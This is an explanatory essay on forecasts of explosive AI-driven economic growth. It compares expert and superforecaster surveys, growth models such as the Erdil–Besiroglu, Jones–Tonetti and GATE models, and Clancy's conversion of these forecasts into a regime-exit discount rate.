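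These figures are probably too low. A quarter of the AI experts put their unconditional 90th percentile for 2045 to 2049 at 10 per cent or higher, so each of them saw at least a one-in-ten chance of growth that fast. They alone should have added about 2.5 percentage points to the pooled probability, but the published figure is 1.4. Bayesian Investor, one of the 35 superforecasters, no longer has a record of their answers to this survey, and the 32 per cent comes from a similar one. If Bayesian Investor answered both surveys alike, that forecast alone should have added about 2.6 points, but the whole group's figure is 0.4. The bell curves may have fitted lopsided forecasts badly, and the researchers also capped growth at 10 per cent so that a few extreme answers would not dominate the measured spread.

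Because of the cap, the pooled results don't distinguish a forecast of 11 per cent growth from one of 50 per cent. The uncapped percentiles provide only limited evidence about growth of 15 per cent. For the rapid scenario, a quarter of the AI experts put their 90th percentile for the late 2040s at about 16 per cent growth or higher. If these experts gave the rapid scenario the same average probability as their colleagues did, 16 per cent, their answers imply a probability of at least 0.4 per cent for growth that fast (a quarter × a tenth × 16 per cent). The probability could be higher because this calculation leaves out everyone else and the other two scenarios.

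It also isn't comparable with the tournament's 25 and 2.75 per cent, which concern world growth in any single year before 2100. A five-year average can hide one year of very fast growth. For example, one year at 15 per cent and four at 2.5 per cent average about 4.9 per cent. The survey also has no question about growth from 2030 to 2044. One economist quoted by Bayesian Investor reasoned that if businesses adopted AI mostly between 2040 and 2045, growth would be much lower in the following five years. Someone with this view could expect an enormous boom and still give a modest forecast for both periods the survey covers.

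### Two other expert panels

A second survey gave similar growth forecasts, although its respondents expected faster AI progress. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys the same experts every month for three years. Its February 2026 survey included a shorter version of the questions, and Karger and colleagues report answers from 231 experts.

LEAP's median economist gave rapid progress a 20 per cent chance, twice the median in the main survey. The median for AI experts was 23 per cent in LEAP and 15 per cent in the main survey. Opinions may have shifted over the winter, since LEAP members answered later than many participants in the main survey, but the panels also consist of different people. Economists' median growth forecast for 2025 to 2029 was 2.5 per cent in both surveys. If progress is rapid, LEAP's economists expected growth of 3.0 per cent, slightly less than the 3.3 per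 cent in the main survey. LEAP's computer scientists, whom the main survey did not cover as a group, expected 5.0 per cent in that scenario, and the middle half of their answers ranged from 3.5 to 9.3 per cent.

For the more distant period, LEAP's economists expected growth of 4.0 per cent under rapid progress and its AI experts expected 6.0 per cent, each a little above the main survey's figure. According to Bayesian Investor, who answered both surveys, LEAP asked about the whole of 2030 to 2050, whereas the main survey asked only about the last five years. Someone who expects growth to accelerate would give a lower figure for the whole period than for its end, so LEAP's members may be more optimistic than the comparison suggests.

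In late 2025 the Kent Clark Center, which regularly polls prominent economists, took a simpler approach by asking whether adopting AI would bring a "substantial increase" in the growth of real income per person in America and Western Europe over the next decade. The Center's *AI and Growth* gives more weight to confident answers. On that basis, 46 per cent of the American panel agreed or strongly agreed, 47 per cent were uncertain and 8 per cent disagreed. The European results were similar, at 44, 50 and 6 per cent.

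The statement doesn't define "substantial". Olivier Blanchard, who agreed with it, thought it more likely than not that AI would add at least 0.5 percentage points to productivity growth. Adding 0.5 points to the official forecasts of about 2 per cent gives roughly the survey economists' 2.5 per cent, so an economist could agree with the statement and still expect growth of only 2.5 per cent. Darrell Duffie chose "agree" despite being unsure about his main scenario, according to his comment in the Kent Clark Center's list of individual answers, which shows how little the categories differ.

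Because the poll didn't specify AI scenarios, it is also unclear whether the uncertain half doubted the technology or its economic effects. Daron Acemoglu, one of the few who disagreed, gave both reasons. He wrote that applications that could substantially raise productivity don't exist yet, and that complex organisations would take time to adopt them.

### Whether people disagree about AI or about economics

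Published forecasts differ much more than the survey medians do. The economist Tom Cunningham lists fourteen in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025). In twelve of them, AI adds between 0.07 and 2.8 percentage points to yearly growth, while the other two describe growth of about 18 and 30 per cent a year. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) puts the gap between the extremes at nearly a quadrillion dollars by 2035.

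The highest and lowest forecasts assume very different technology. Acemoglu's 0.07 percentage points a year is the lowest. He assumes that AI could affect 20 per cent of tasks in the US economy and that firms will find it profitable to automate 23 per cent of those within ten years, or 4.6 per cent of all tasks. He expects firms to save 27 per cent of the labour cost on each. Korinek and Suh get 18 per cent growth by assuming that machines can do all human work within twenty years. The 30 per cent forecast comes from a model by the research group Epoch AI in which huge investment in computing automates most tasks within two decades. Its lead author, Ege Erdil, does not expect such growth in the next ten years.

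Cunningham (2025), in *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI*, observes that most academic forecasts assume no further improvement in AI capabilities. He concludes that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". If he is right, economists who came to expect much more capable AI would raise their growth forecasts.

Karger and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion by splitting the variance of the pooled forecasts (the average squared distance from the mean) into four parts. The table gives each part's share of the total for the economists.

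| Source of the spread | 2025–29 | 2045–49 |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% |
| Each person's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| Disagreement about how likely the scenarios are | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Most of the spread in the forecasts comes from each forecaster's own uncertainty. Almost all the rest comes from disagreement about growth within a scenario, which is more than 50 times as large as disagreement about how likely the scenarios are.

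However, this method can make disagreement about the probability of rapid progress look small even when it is large. Its contribution to the total variance equals the variance of the economists' probabilities for rapid progress multiplied by d², where d is the difference in average expected growth between the rapid scenario and the other two. For 2025 to 2029, d is only about 1 percentage point. If half the economists had been certain of rapid progress and the other half certain that it wouldn't happen, the variance of their probabilities would be 0.25, the largest possible, but its contribution would still be only about a tenth of the present total. The 0.3 per cent therefore largely reflects the economists' belief that even very capable AI would change growth little, and doesn't show that they agree about how capable AI will become.

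Some choices in the analysis reduce the figure further. Karger and colleagues combined the slow and moderate scenarios because they had asked for a range of growth only for the rapid scenario and the unconditional forecast, but the economists disagreed more about slow progress than about rapid progress. The 10 per cent cap also makes d smaller. If someone expects 30 per cent growth with rapid progress and 3 per cent without it, the cap cuts the difference from 27 to 7 percentage points.

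The scenario dates also don't match the growth periods. The scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030, but the first growth period ends in 2029, before AI has to reach the described level. The second starts fifteen years later, and the scenarios don't cover what happens to AI in between. One participant may assume that progress stops in 2030 and another that it speeds up. Their disagreement would appear in the analysis as one about economics, although it is about AI.

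The blogger Bayesian Investor, one of the participants, gave moderate progress a 48 per cent chance and rapid progress 49 per cent, but expected AI and robots to replace most human labour during the 2030s in either case. The choice of scenario therefore made little difference to the blogger's forecast for 2050. Bayesian Investor suggests that many other participants may have assumed that AI would stall soon after 2030, which would let them avoid unusual predictions.

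Karger and colleagues acknowledge that people may have read the scenarios differently, but think this had a limited effect. The written reasons suggest that people understood the scenarios in broadly the same way, and those who departed from the descriptions mostly assumed faster progress in mental work and slower progress in robotics. This is a reasonable defence of the 2030 descriptions, but it doesn't cover later years.

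Capability and adoption may not stay distinct for long either. Bayesian Investor argues that sufficiently capable AI could run new companies with few human employees, and that these companies would displace slower competitors. Past technologies spread only as fast as existing firms reorganised, so their history would be a poor guide to how fast AI will spread. People who disagree about how fast businesses will adopt AI may therefore be disagreeing about whether AI can run a business.

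Karger and colleagues have evidence of some disagreement about the economics. They told AI experts to assume the same rapid progress by 2030, and the middle half of the experts' central forecasts for growth in the late 2040s ranged from 3.1 to 10.0 per cent. Different assumptions about AI after 2030 could explain part of this range, but probably not all of it, because respondents often disagreed about adoption, politics and the workforce in their written reasons. Cunningham's claim could still be right about the published forecasts, whose assumptions about AI differ far more than the survey's scenarios do.

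Karger and colleagues raise the possibility that participants also stayed too close to past growth rates, which the survey displayed prominently beside the questions. People may not work through a scenario's consequences even when it is described in detail. Cunningham (2026), in *Taking AGI Literally*, recalls working on the economics of AI for two years without really asking what the world would be like if computers could do everything that people do. On reflection, he decided that this might happen and that "things would go bananas" if it did. This is one economist's experience, but some participants may have answered the rapid scenario without that kind of reflection. If so, their forecasts would be closer to ordinary growth than their own assumptions about AI justify.

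The newsletter Thinking Aides asks why researchers with access to policymakers collect beliefs about the future instead of policy ideas that experts and the public could agree on. Karger and colleagues did ask about six policies, and 72 per cent of the economists supported retraining for workers who lose their jobs to automation. Estimating the value of such a policy still requires a view of how the economy will develop, and the economists doubted that retraining could keep up if AI progress is rapid.

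## What would have to happen for output to grow 15 per cent a year

Economists with very different growth forecasts often use similar equations. In these equations, output depends on labour, on capital such as machines and buildings, and on ideas, which determine how much a given amount of labour and capital can produce. Firms can add machines by investing, but they can't expand the supply of workers in the same way. AI could remove this limit by doing people's work, and it could also speed up the discovery of ideas. Models in which growth reaches 15 per cent a year rely on one or both of these changes. Economists disagree mainly about what would slow these changes down.

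### When firms can build workers

A common starting point is

Y = A × L^0.7 × K^0.3

where Y is output, L is the number of workers, K is capital and A is the level of productivity, which rises with new ideas. If capital doubles and the workforce stays the same, output rises by only 23 per cent, because 2^0.3 is about 1.23. The next doubling of capital costs twice as much and again adds 23 per cent, so investment alone cannot sustain fast growth. If AI systems can do everything that workers do, investment can double L as well as K. Output then doubles too, which pays for the next doubling, and growth continues at the same rate without any new ideas.

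That rate depends on how much of its output the economy invests and on the cost of an artificial worker. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that growth exceeds 30 per cent a year if

c ≤ 150,000 × s^(10/7)

Here s is the share of output invested, and c is the cost of the computing power an AI system needs to do one person's work. They estimate c at about $15,000, from 2023 hardware prices and an estimate of how much computation the human brain performs. At that cost, the economy would have to invest about 20 per cent of its output to grow 30 per cent a year, and that level of investment is normal for a rich country. Growth in this model is proportional to s, so 15 per cent growth would require investing only 10 per cent of output.

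These figures ignore wear and obsolescence. If machines and computers lost 15 per cent of their value each year, growth of 15 per cent would require investing about 20 per cent of output. The estimate for the brain matters more, because it could easily be ten times too low. With c at $150,000, growth of 30 per cent would require investing all output, and growth of 15 per cent would require investing half. Computing prices have been halving about every two and a half years. At that rate they would fall tenfold in a little over eight years, which would reduce the investment needed. But c also leaves out the cost of robots, and an industrial welding robot costs around $100,000.

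Another objection is that doubling the number of workers and machines resembles doubling the population, which produces more of the same goods without making anyone richer. Erdil and Besiroglu accept part of this, but reply that people could become much richer even without new technology, because giving everyone in a country the living standard of its wealthiest residents would multiply its output many times.

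### When more output yields more ideas

AI could also raise A by doing research. Erdil and Besiroglu describe this with two equations:

Y = A × K^β

growth rate of A = constant × I^λ / A^φ

K now stands for everything that firms can build, including AI workers, and β measures how much output rises as K grows. If β is 1, doubling K doubles output. I is spending on research. The exponent λ measures how much extra spending helps, and φ measures how much harder it becomes to find new ideas as knowledge accumulates.

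If research spending doubles and stays at the higher level, A grows faster for a while, until the difficulty of finding further ideas cancels out the extra spending. By then A is 2^(λ/φ) times as high as it would otherwise have been. Doubling both K and research spending therefore eventually multiplies output by 2^(β + λ/φ). Growth speeds up if output more than doubles, which requires

β + λ/φ > 1

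Work on the US economy by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues implies that λ/φ is about 0.32, so β has to exceed 0.68 for growth to accelerate. If β is 1, doubling the inputs multiplies output by 2.5. The economy then has 25 per cent more output for each unit of input, and can double its inputs again in less time. If the first doubling takes five years, which is growth of about 15 per cent a year, the next takes four years, the one after that 3.2, and so on. These times add up to 25 years, at which point output in the model becomes infinite. Real output can't become infinite, so something the equations leave out would have to stop the acceleration. If β is only 0.6, output rises 1.9-fold with each doubling of inputs, and every doubling takes longer than the last.

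Today firms can build capital but not workers, so β is about 0.3, the sum is about 0.6 and growth doesn't accelerate.

In their review of such models, Trammell and Korinek find that automating research alone might not raise growth dramatically, but fully automating production would, even if people still did all the research. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) identify two feedback loops that could make up for ideas becoming harder to find: progress in one field of research helps other fields, and higher output funds more research. In a simulation based on recent trends in AI, they fully automate software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors, and growth becomes infinite within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation advances fast enough, but how fast it will advance is one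 of the main disputes.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), which models the US economy up to 2030, gives research a much smaller role. In its most extreme scenario, spending on research ends up 32 per cent higher than it would be without AI. That would eventually raise the stock of ideas by about 10 per cent, but the increase by 2030 is only 0.6 per cent. Korinek is an author of both papers, and the results differ largely because of one assumption. In *Economic Scenarios*, research makes people more productive but does not improve AI, whose progress is set in advance. Korinek, Jones and colleagues therefore describe their estimate of the research effect as a likely lower bound.

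AI research also might not speed itself up. The usual test is whether algorithms have improved faster than the research inputs behind them have grown. If so, and if better algorithms allow more AI researchers to run on the same computers, each improvement makes the next one come faster. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues, however, that research can't always be divided among many researchers working at once. If one experiment has to finish before anyone can design the next, a million extra AI researchers might add little. In the equation above, that would mean a low λ.

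### Tasks that machines cannot do

The best-developed case for slower growth is that production depends on many different tasks, and plentiful output from some doesn't make up for a shortage of others. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call the scarce tasks weak links. How much the scarce tasks hold output back depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can replace another. If σ is below 1, every task is essential. Suppose that AI does tasks accounting for a share x of costs so cheaply that their output is effectively unlimited, and nothing else changes. Total output is then multiplied by

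(1 / (1 − x))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software is about 2 per cent of the US economy, so with σ at 0.5, unlimited free software would raise GDP by about 2 per cent. Jones and Tonetti also consider all cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP. With their preferred σ of 0.3, even an unlimited supply of such work would raise output by less than a fifth.

However, the formula holds fixed the amount of work done on tasks that AI can't do. People who no longer had to write software or reports could move to those tasks and relieve the shortage. Erdil and Besiroglu let labour and other inputs move freely to the remaining tasks. This changes the exponent from σ/(1 − σ) to 1/(1 − σ) and raises the output gain from automating a third of the economy from less than a fifth to nearly four-fifths. The difference is larger when AI can do most tasks. The table shows how many times larger output becomes under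 each formula.

| Share of tasks left to people | Inputs stay put, σ = 0.3 | Inputs move, σ = 0.3 | Inputs move, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 per cent | 1.8 | 7.2 | 16 |
| 10 per cent | 2.7 | 27 | 100 |
| 5 per cent | 3.6 | 72 | 400 |

All of these are level effects, but a large enough level effect takes many years of fast growth to complete. If people keep a tenth of the tasks and σ is 0.3, output could grow by 15 per cent a year for about seven years if inputs stay where they are, and for more than 23 years if they move. The lower figures are probably closer to the truth over a few years, since an office worker can't quickly become an electrician, but over decades people and investment would move.

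The higher figures also have a weakness, since they assume unlimited AI. Erdil and Besiroglu note that if AI added only nine times the present input to each task, output could rise at most tenfold, even with every task automated. They estimated in 2023 that all the world's computing hardware could run at most about 100 million artificial workers, fewer than the US workforce of 165 million.

Nobody knows what share of tasks people will keep. Erdil and Besiroglu suggest that people might insist on a human for 5 to 10 per cent of current tasks, much as audiences prefer to watch human chess players although computers play better. The share could be higher if AI is unreliable and people have to supervise it. Erdil and Besiroglu treat 25 per cent as a pessimistic case.

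History supports the idea of weak links. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did 33 per cent of tasks in the US economy in 1950 and 81 per cent in 2023, yet growth did not take off. Automation still mattered a great deal, because machines improve much faster than people. If businesses had automated nothing further after 1950, the US would have lost at least 87 per cent of its productivity growth since then.

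They then project growth in two ways. If machines keep improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as they have in private business as a whole, growth rises only from 2.0 to 2.5 per cent by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry, where the gap is 9.5 points, growth reaches 6.1 per cent in 2030 and 9.6 per cent in 2040. Unless people must always do some essential task, income in this second case becomes infinite before 2060, so growth would pass 15 per cent between 2040 and 2060. Jones (2026) concludes in a companion paper, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, that growth speeds up only once AI has removed the vast majority of weak links.

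The figure of 3.6 points depends heavily on estimates from ChatGPT's research tool, which Jones and Tonetti used because they had no direct record of when firms automated each task. If automation happened at half the pace ChatGPT reported, the gap between machines and people in private business falls to 0.1 points. Jones and Tonetti also describe their numbers as preliminary. In the version discussed in Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), the fastest scenario had growth of 13 per cent by 2040. The blogger thinks the weak links are real but won't last long, and expects growth of at least 30 per cent by then, mainly because automation could come earlier than Jones assumes.

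### Construction, energy, rules and statistics

Several other obstacles could hold growth below 15 per cent even if AI could do almost any job. Erdil and Besiroglu go through nine objections and try to quantify them.

**Construction.** Factories, power stations and data centres take years to build. In the model where firms can build workers, a delay of a few years between investing in an AI system and having it work reduces growth only slightly, because the economy still reinvests the same share of its output. It is less clear whether an economy can expand its physical capital fast enough. China managed 15 per cent in its best years using foreign machines and methods, but without AI or advanced robots.

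Clinical trials and physical tests would still take time, which would lower the return on research, λ/φ. If λ/φ were 0.1 instead of 0.32, β would have to exceed 0.9 for growth to accelerate. Erdil and Besiroglu think it very unlikely that the difficulty of research would prevent explosive growth, because growth from building more AI workers needs no new ideas.

**Energy and land.** The sunlight reaching the Earth carries about a thousand times as much energy as people use, and people have built on about 1.5 million of the 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. If the land they needed grew in proportion to output, output could still grow by 15 per cent a year for about 30 years before they had built on all of it. These figures limit how large the economy can become, but energy could run short much sooner if people can't build power stations quickly enough.

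Erdil and Besiroglu also make a rough estimate from history. The growth rate has risen about thirtyfold since agriculture began, and in that time one major new bottleneck appeared, when population stopped keeping pace with output. From this record, they estimate a 40 per cent chance of another bottleneck before the growth rate rises tenfold. The same method gives about 32 per cent for the fivefold rise needed to reach 15 per cent a year. They think the true chance is substantially lower than 40 per cent, because firms can already build so many of the inputs that matter.

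**Regulation.** A law that requires a human judge or doctor has the same effect on output as machines being unable to do the job. In the table above, output could still rise sevenfold with a quarter of all tasks reserved for people, if inputs could move. Limits on training AI systems would delay growth instead, and would become harder to enforce each year as algorithms improved. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that governments could keep such limits in place for decades, given the money and military power at stake. They point to Britain, which banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution. Smugglers got around the bans, and the government had abandoned them by the 1840s. This is only one case, and Britain was trying to keep a technology from its rivals. Countries that all feared the same technology might cooperate better.

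**Adoption.** Even a very large rise in output can mean modest annual growth if it happens slowly. A ten-thousandfold rise spread evenly over 80 years is growth of about 12 per cent a year, and over 40 years it is about 26 per cent. Erdil and Besiroglu think that full automation would come at most 40 years after AI first noticeably affects growth. They also expect most of the growth to come near the end, because automating the last few tasks removes the last bottlenecks. Slow adoption could therefore keep average growth low for decades and still end with one very fast year, which is all the 15 per cent question requires.

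**Statistics.** GDP leaves out much of the value of free services such as search engines and online encyclopedias, but the known gaps are small. One estimate is that counting free content would have added 0.03 percentage points a year to US growth between 1995 and 2014, and other estimates are a few tenths of a point at most. Statisticians would have to miss more than half of all growth to report less than 15 per cent when the true rate was 30. Erdil and Besiroglu think errors large enough to hide explosive growth are unlikely, because statistical agencies would have the money and a strong reason to improve their methods.

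### What the published scenarios assume

The lowest estimate and one of the highest use nearly the same formula. When AI makes some tasks cheaper, the rise in productivity is roughly

labour's share of income × share of work done with AI × gain on that work

With labour earning 60 per cent of income, Acemoglu's assumptions give 0.6 × 4.6 per cent × 27 per cent, or about 0.7 per cent over ten years, which is 0.07 percentage points a year. The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel disputed some of his inputs and got 0.7 points a year, ten times as much.

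Korinek and colleagues apply a more detailed version of this formula to the United States in a paper published by the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic. The table gives the main assumptions for the start of 2030 in the paper's three scenarios, and the resulting growth over the previous twelve months. Without AI, the economy would grow by 2 per cent a year.

| Scenario | Tasks AI can affect | Share of these done with AI | Productivity gain where used | GDP growth | GDP compared with no AI |
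|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 20% | 20% | 35% | 2.4% | +1.6% |
| Substantial | 30% | 40% | 57% | 5.4% | +8.3% |
| Extreme | 50% | 60% | 123% | 15.4% | +32.4% |

In the extreme scenario, AI does 30 per cent of the work that people did before (50 per cent × 60 per cent). The share in mid-2026 is 1.4 per cent, so it would have to grow about twentyfold in three and a half years. Productivity rises by 13 per cent, and most of the rest of the gain in GDP comes from investment, which makes the capital stock 56 per cent larger than it would have been. Growth therefore comes from building workers, but only for cognitive work.

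In the extreme scenario, growth reaches 15 per cent even though AI makes no progress in manual work and research contributes almost nothing. Wages for cognitive workers are 11.5 per cent lower than without AI, and nearly 18 per cent of these workers are unemployed. Korinek and colleagues leave politics out of the model, but unemployment on this scale would probably lead voters to demand limits on AI, which could slow growth. The scenario would also fall short of a yes to the tournament's question, which was about world growth. The United States produces roughly a quarter of world output, so if it grew by 15 per cent and other countries by 3 per cent, world growth would be about 6 per cent.

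*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), written for the research organisation RAND Corporation, compares two scenarios for 2025 to 2045. In one, AI remains a tool that helps people work and do research. In the other, AI agents can replace workers and researchers, and the economy can keep adding more agents. Across 1,000 simulations with different assumptions, growth averaged 2.0 per cent a year with tools and 5.8 per cent with agents, compared with 1.8 per cent without AI. A few simulations with enormous growth raised the average for agents, and the median was 4.6 per cent.

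Growth averages only 5.8 per cent in a world where AI can replace any worker, partly because the simulations devote between 0.3 and 10 per cent of output to computing. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, growth of 30 per cent requires about 14 per cent of output to go to AI workers, which is 70 per cent of all investment. Sytsma also varies the number of AI workers that a given amount of computing can support by a factor of a thousand, and this affects growth more than any other assumption. Growth also accelerates late in the period, which a twenty-year average does not show. Where AI agents made up at least 90 per cent of researchers, growth by 2045 was at least 15 percentage points higher than with tools. The simulations include no explicit limit on energy and assume that AI is safe and that the transition causes no disruption.

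Korinek and Suh's model, which produces growth of 18 per cent, does include one physical limit, a fixed supply of materials.

Epoch AI's GATE model calculates how much investment in AI would be worthwhile. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that growth can exceed 20 per cent a year once AI can do 30 per cent of tasks, and that 30 per cent growth requires AI to be able to do 50 to 70 per cent of them. These growth rates depend on how much is invested. On the model's standard settings, the best amount to invest in AI in 2025 was $25 trillion, about 24 per cent of world output. The largest project announced at the time, OpenAI's Stargate, was to cost $500 billion.

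Potlogea and Ho call the standard forecast of 23 per cent growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. To make the model more realistic, they added three obstacles: AI companies capture only part of the value they create, investors are unsure how much work AI will be able to do, and workers who lose their tasks cannot move to others. With these obstacles, growth was 12 per cent when AI could do 40 per cent of tasks, and it still passed 30 per cent around full automation. The two obstacles that affect investment reduced the optimal AI investment for 2025 to about 15 per cent of world output, still many times what anyone was spending.

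Potlogea and Ho take this gap partly as a sign that the world invests too little in AI. It could equally mean that the model is wrong, because investors have a strong incentive to notice an opportunity of this size. Potlogea and Ho acknowledge this, and say they cannot identify the main cause. The model omits the slow spread of technology and the difficulty of building robots, which would reduce growth, but it also omits general improvements in productivity, which would increase it.

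### How likely the modellers think it is

These growth rates don't show how likely such growth is. Korinek and colleagues decline to say how likely their three scenarios are, and GATE rejects its own standard forecast. The share of RAND simulations with very fast growth isn't a probability either, because it depends on the ranges Sytsma chose, several of which the RAND report labels highly speculative. A model can show that 15 per cent growth follows from certain assumptions, but estimating how likely that growth is also requires judging how likely the assumptions are and how far to trust the model.

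According to Erdil and Besiroglu, Davidson gave a tentative 30 per cent chance in 2021 that explosive growth would occur this century if sufficiently advanced AI is developed. Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance at about even, and they consider anything below 20 per cent unreasonably low if AI can do most or all tasks.

Erdil and Besiroglu rate five of the nine objections they consider as unlikely to prevent explosive growth and the other four as very unlikely. These ratings are compatible with even odds of explosive growth, because five independent obstacles, each with a 13 per cent chance of preventing it, would together do so half the time. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that the obstacles are not independent. If AI is very good at solving problems, it will probably help with several of them at once. That makes the combined risk smaller, but they are also cautious more generally because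 the equations have never been tested on an economy like this.

Erdil and Besiroglu give even odds in their introduction that widespread automation and explosive growth will both happen by 2100, but in their conclusion the even odds are for explosive growth on the assumption that AI can do nearly all tasks. The two statements agree only if such AI is almost certain to arrive. If it has a 75 per cent chance of arriving by 2100, the even odds in the conclusion imply an overall probability of about 38 per cent. The same adjustment reduces Davidson's 30 per cent to about 23 per cent.

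The tournament's superforecasters gave a 2.75 per cent chance of a year of 15 per cent growth and a 75 per cent chance of artificial general intelligence by 2100. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a rough estimate of 4 per cent for the chance that such AI would produce such a year. The same calculation for the AI experts gives about 29 per cent (25 divided by 87), close to Davidson's figure. The AI in the tournament question might be less capable than the AI Davidson had in mind, which would justify a lower number. But 15 per cent growth is also much easier to reach than 30 per cent, so the superforecasters were far more sceptical than the modellers about what such AI would do to growth.

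Potlogea and Ho argue against confidence in either direction and give no single probability. They say, for example, that putting the chance of explosive growth by 2100 below 1 per cent or above 99 per cent is probably too confident. Almost every forecast in the debate falls between those two figures, including the superforecasters' 2.75 per cent, although that forecast is for the lower threshold.

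## Turning a growth forecast into a discount rate

Clancy discounts later benefits using a yearly probability that the world changes radically. The tournament's growth forecast is one possible source for that probability.

### Regime exit

Clancy assumes that the world is now in a period when long-run trends are a usable guide to what a policy will do. This period lasts another year with probability p and ends with probability 1 − p. The events that would end it, called regime exits, include explosive growth, extinction, a nuclear war that destroys civilisation, and any other change that makes the effects of policy too hard to forecast.

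The total wellbeing that people can expect, now and in the future, is then

V = sum over all years t of [ p^t × n(t) × u(t) + (1 − p^t) × n̂(t) × û(t) ]

Here n(t) is the number of people alive in year t if no exit has happened, and u(t) is each person's wellbeing. The versions with hats are the same quantities after an exit. The chance of t years without an exit is p^t, because the world has to avoid one every year.

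Clancy values a policy by calculating V with and without it and taking the difference. In the basic model, the policy does not change the chance of an exit or how well people live afterwards, so the second half of the expression is the same in both totals and cancels. This leaves the policy's effect in each year before an exit, multiplied by p^t.

An ordinary discount rate r does the same thing by dividing a benefit by (1 + r)^t. The two match when r = (1 − p)/p, which is very close to 1 − p when exits are rare. When p is 0.98, r is 2.04 per cent.

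Unusually, though, Clancy values future people no less than present ones, and discounts their gains only because the policy may not produce them. Discounting for this reason is clearly right for extinction, since a policy can't help anyone once everybody is dead, but it is more debatable for a boom. A vaccine that scientists discover in the 2030s might be just as useful in a very rich world, or AI might have found it soon afterwards anyway. Leaving such effects out of the sum amounts to assuming that they average out to zero.

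### From a forecast for 2100 to a yearly chance

The tournament's forecasts are for the whole period to 2100, but the model needs a chance for each year. If the yearly chance is constant and the probability of an exit within N years is P, then

yearly chance = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/N)

Clancy counts 77 years, from 2023 to 2100, and builds P from two forecasts. The first is for extinction from any cause except an engineered pandemic, which Clancy models separately. The experts' median forecast was 6 per cent for extinction from all causes and 1 per cent for extinction from engineered pathogens. Removing the engineered-pathogen risk gives 1 − 0.94/0.99, or about 5.1 per cent. The other forecast is for a year of 15 per cent growth, which Clancy uses as a proxy for transformative AI.

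| | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction by 2100, except from engineered pandemics | 0.9% | 5.1% |
| Year of 15 per cent growth by 2100 | 2.75% | 25% |
| Regime exit by 2100 (sum) | 3.65% | 30.1% |
| Yearly chance of exit | 0.05% | 0.46% |

The growth forecast accounts for about five-sixths of the experts' total, so its weaknesses carry over to the yearly figure. In the later survey that Hadshar reports, the AI experts' median was 5 per cent instead of 25. With that number, the chance of an exit by 2100 falls to 10.1 per cent and the yearly chance falls to 0.14 per cent, less than a third of Clancy's figure.

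Clancy also tried a broader definition that counts any catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity, not just extinction. This raises the superforecasters' estimate of the yearly chance to 0.15 per cent and the experts' to 0.7 per cent. He thinks the broader definition probably overstates the risk of an exit, because civilisation could recover and continue roughly as before.

### Making the pandemic forecast conditional

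In the same appendix, Clancy also uses the exit probability to estimate how dangerous engineered pandemics would be in a world like today's. This matters because the main worry about faster science is that it would help people make new pathogens. The tournament's biosecurity experts gave a 10.25 per cent chance that by 2100 such a pathogen would kill more than 1 per cent of humanity within five years. But some of them may have chosen a low number because they expected AI to transform the world first. If so, their estimate for a world without that transformation would be higher.

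Clancy assumes that these pandemics cannot happen after an exit, which gives

probability of a pandemic = probability if there is no exit × probability of no exit

The experts' yearly figure implies a 70.1 per cent chance of no exit by 2100, after rounding. Dividing their 10.25 per cent by 0.701 gives 14.62 per cent. The same step raises the superforecasters' figure only from 4 to 4.16 per cent, because they thought an exit very unlikely. A higher growth forecast therefore makes science look more dangerous, even though the growth question was not about disease.

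The adjustment is probably too large. It assumes that no world that exits by 2100 has an engineered pandemic, but a world that exits in 2090 would first have 67 years in which one could happen. If pandemics and exits each had a constant yearly probability, the experts' forecasts would imply a conditional probability of about 12 per cent. Clancy accepts errors in this direction because he is checking whether science is still worthwhile under pessimistic assumptions about its dangers.

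### Why Clancy discounts at 2 per cent

The tournament figures range from 0.05 to 0.7 per cent a year. A rate of 0.2 per cent, roughly in the middle, would mean an even chance that the world still looks mostly like today's in 350 years. Clancy thinks this overstates the world's stability. The forecasts stop at 2100, and the past could stop being a guide for reasons other than catastrophe or very fast growth. For discounting, he therefore adds up three other estimates instead.

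The largest is 1.6 per cent a year for transformative AI. Clancy worked at Open Philanthropy, which had run an essay contest about AI. Members of its internal panel put the chance of artificial general intelligence by 2043 at about 10 to 45 per cent. A yearly chance of 1.6 per cent gives a 27.5 per cent chance over twenty years, the midpoint of that range.

Another 0.08 per cent is for extinction from causes other than AI. The philosopher Toby Ord put the total risk of existential catastrophe over about a century at one in six and the risk from AI at one in ten, which leaves one in fifteen for other causes. The last 0.3 per cent is for a major economic break. The economist Thomas Philippon finds one large change in the productivity trend since the Industrial Revolution, in the 1930s. Clancy dates that revolution to 1700, which makes about one break in 300 years.

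The sum is 1.98 per cent, which Clancy rounds to 2 per cent, so p is 0.98. At that rate, the chance of an exit by 2100 is 79 per cent, compared with the 30.1 and 3.65 per cent he derived from the tournament.

Most of this increase arises because the panel forecast artificial general intelligence, whereas the tournament figures are for 15 per cent growth. Much less of it comes from asking people who expect faster progress. The tournament's median forecasts for artificial general intelligence by 2100, about 75 per cent for superforecasters and 87 per cent for AI experts, convert in the same way to 1.8 and 2.6 per cent a year. The superforecasters' answers can therefore support a discount rate of 0.05 per cent or 1.8 per cent, depending on whether 15 per cent growth or artificial general intelligence counts as an exit.

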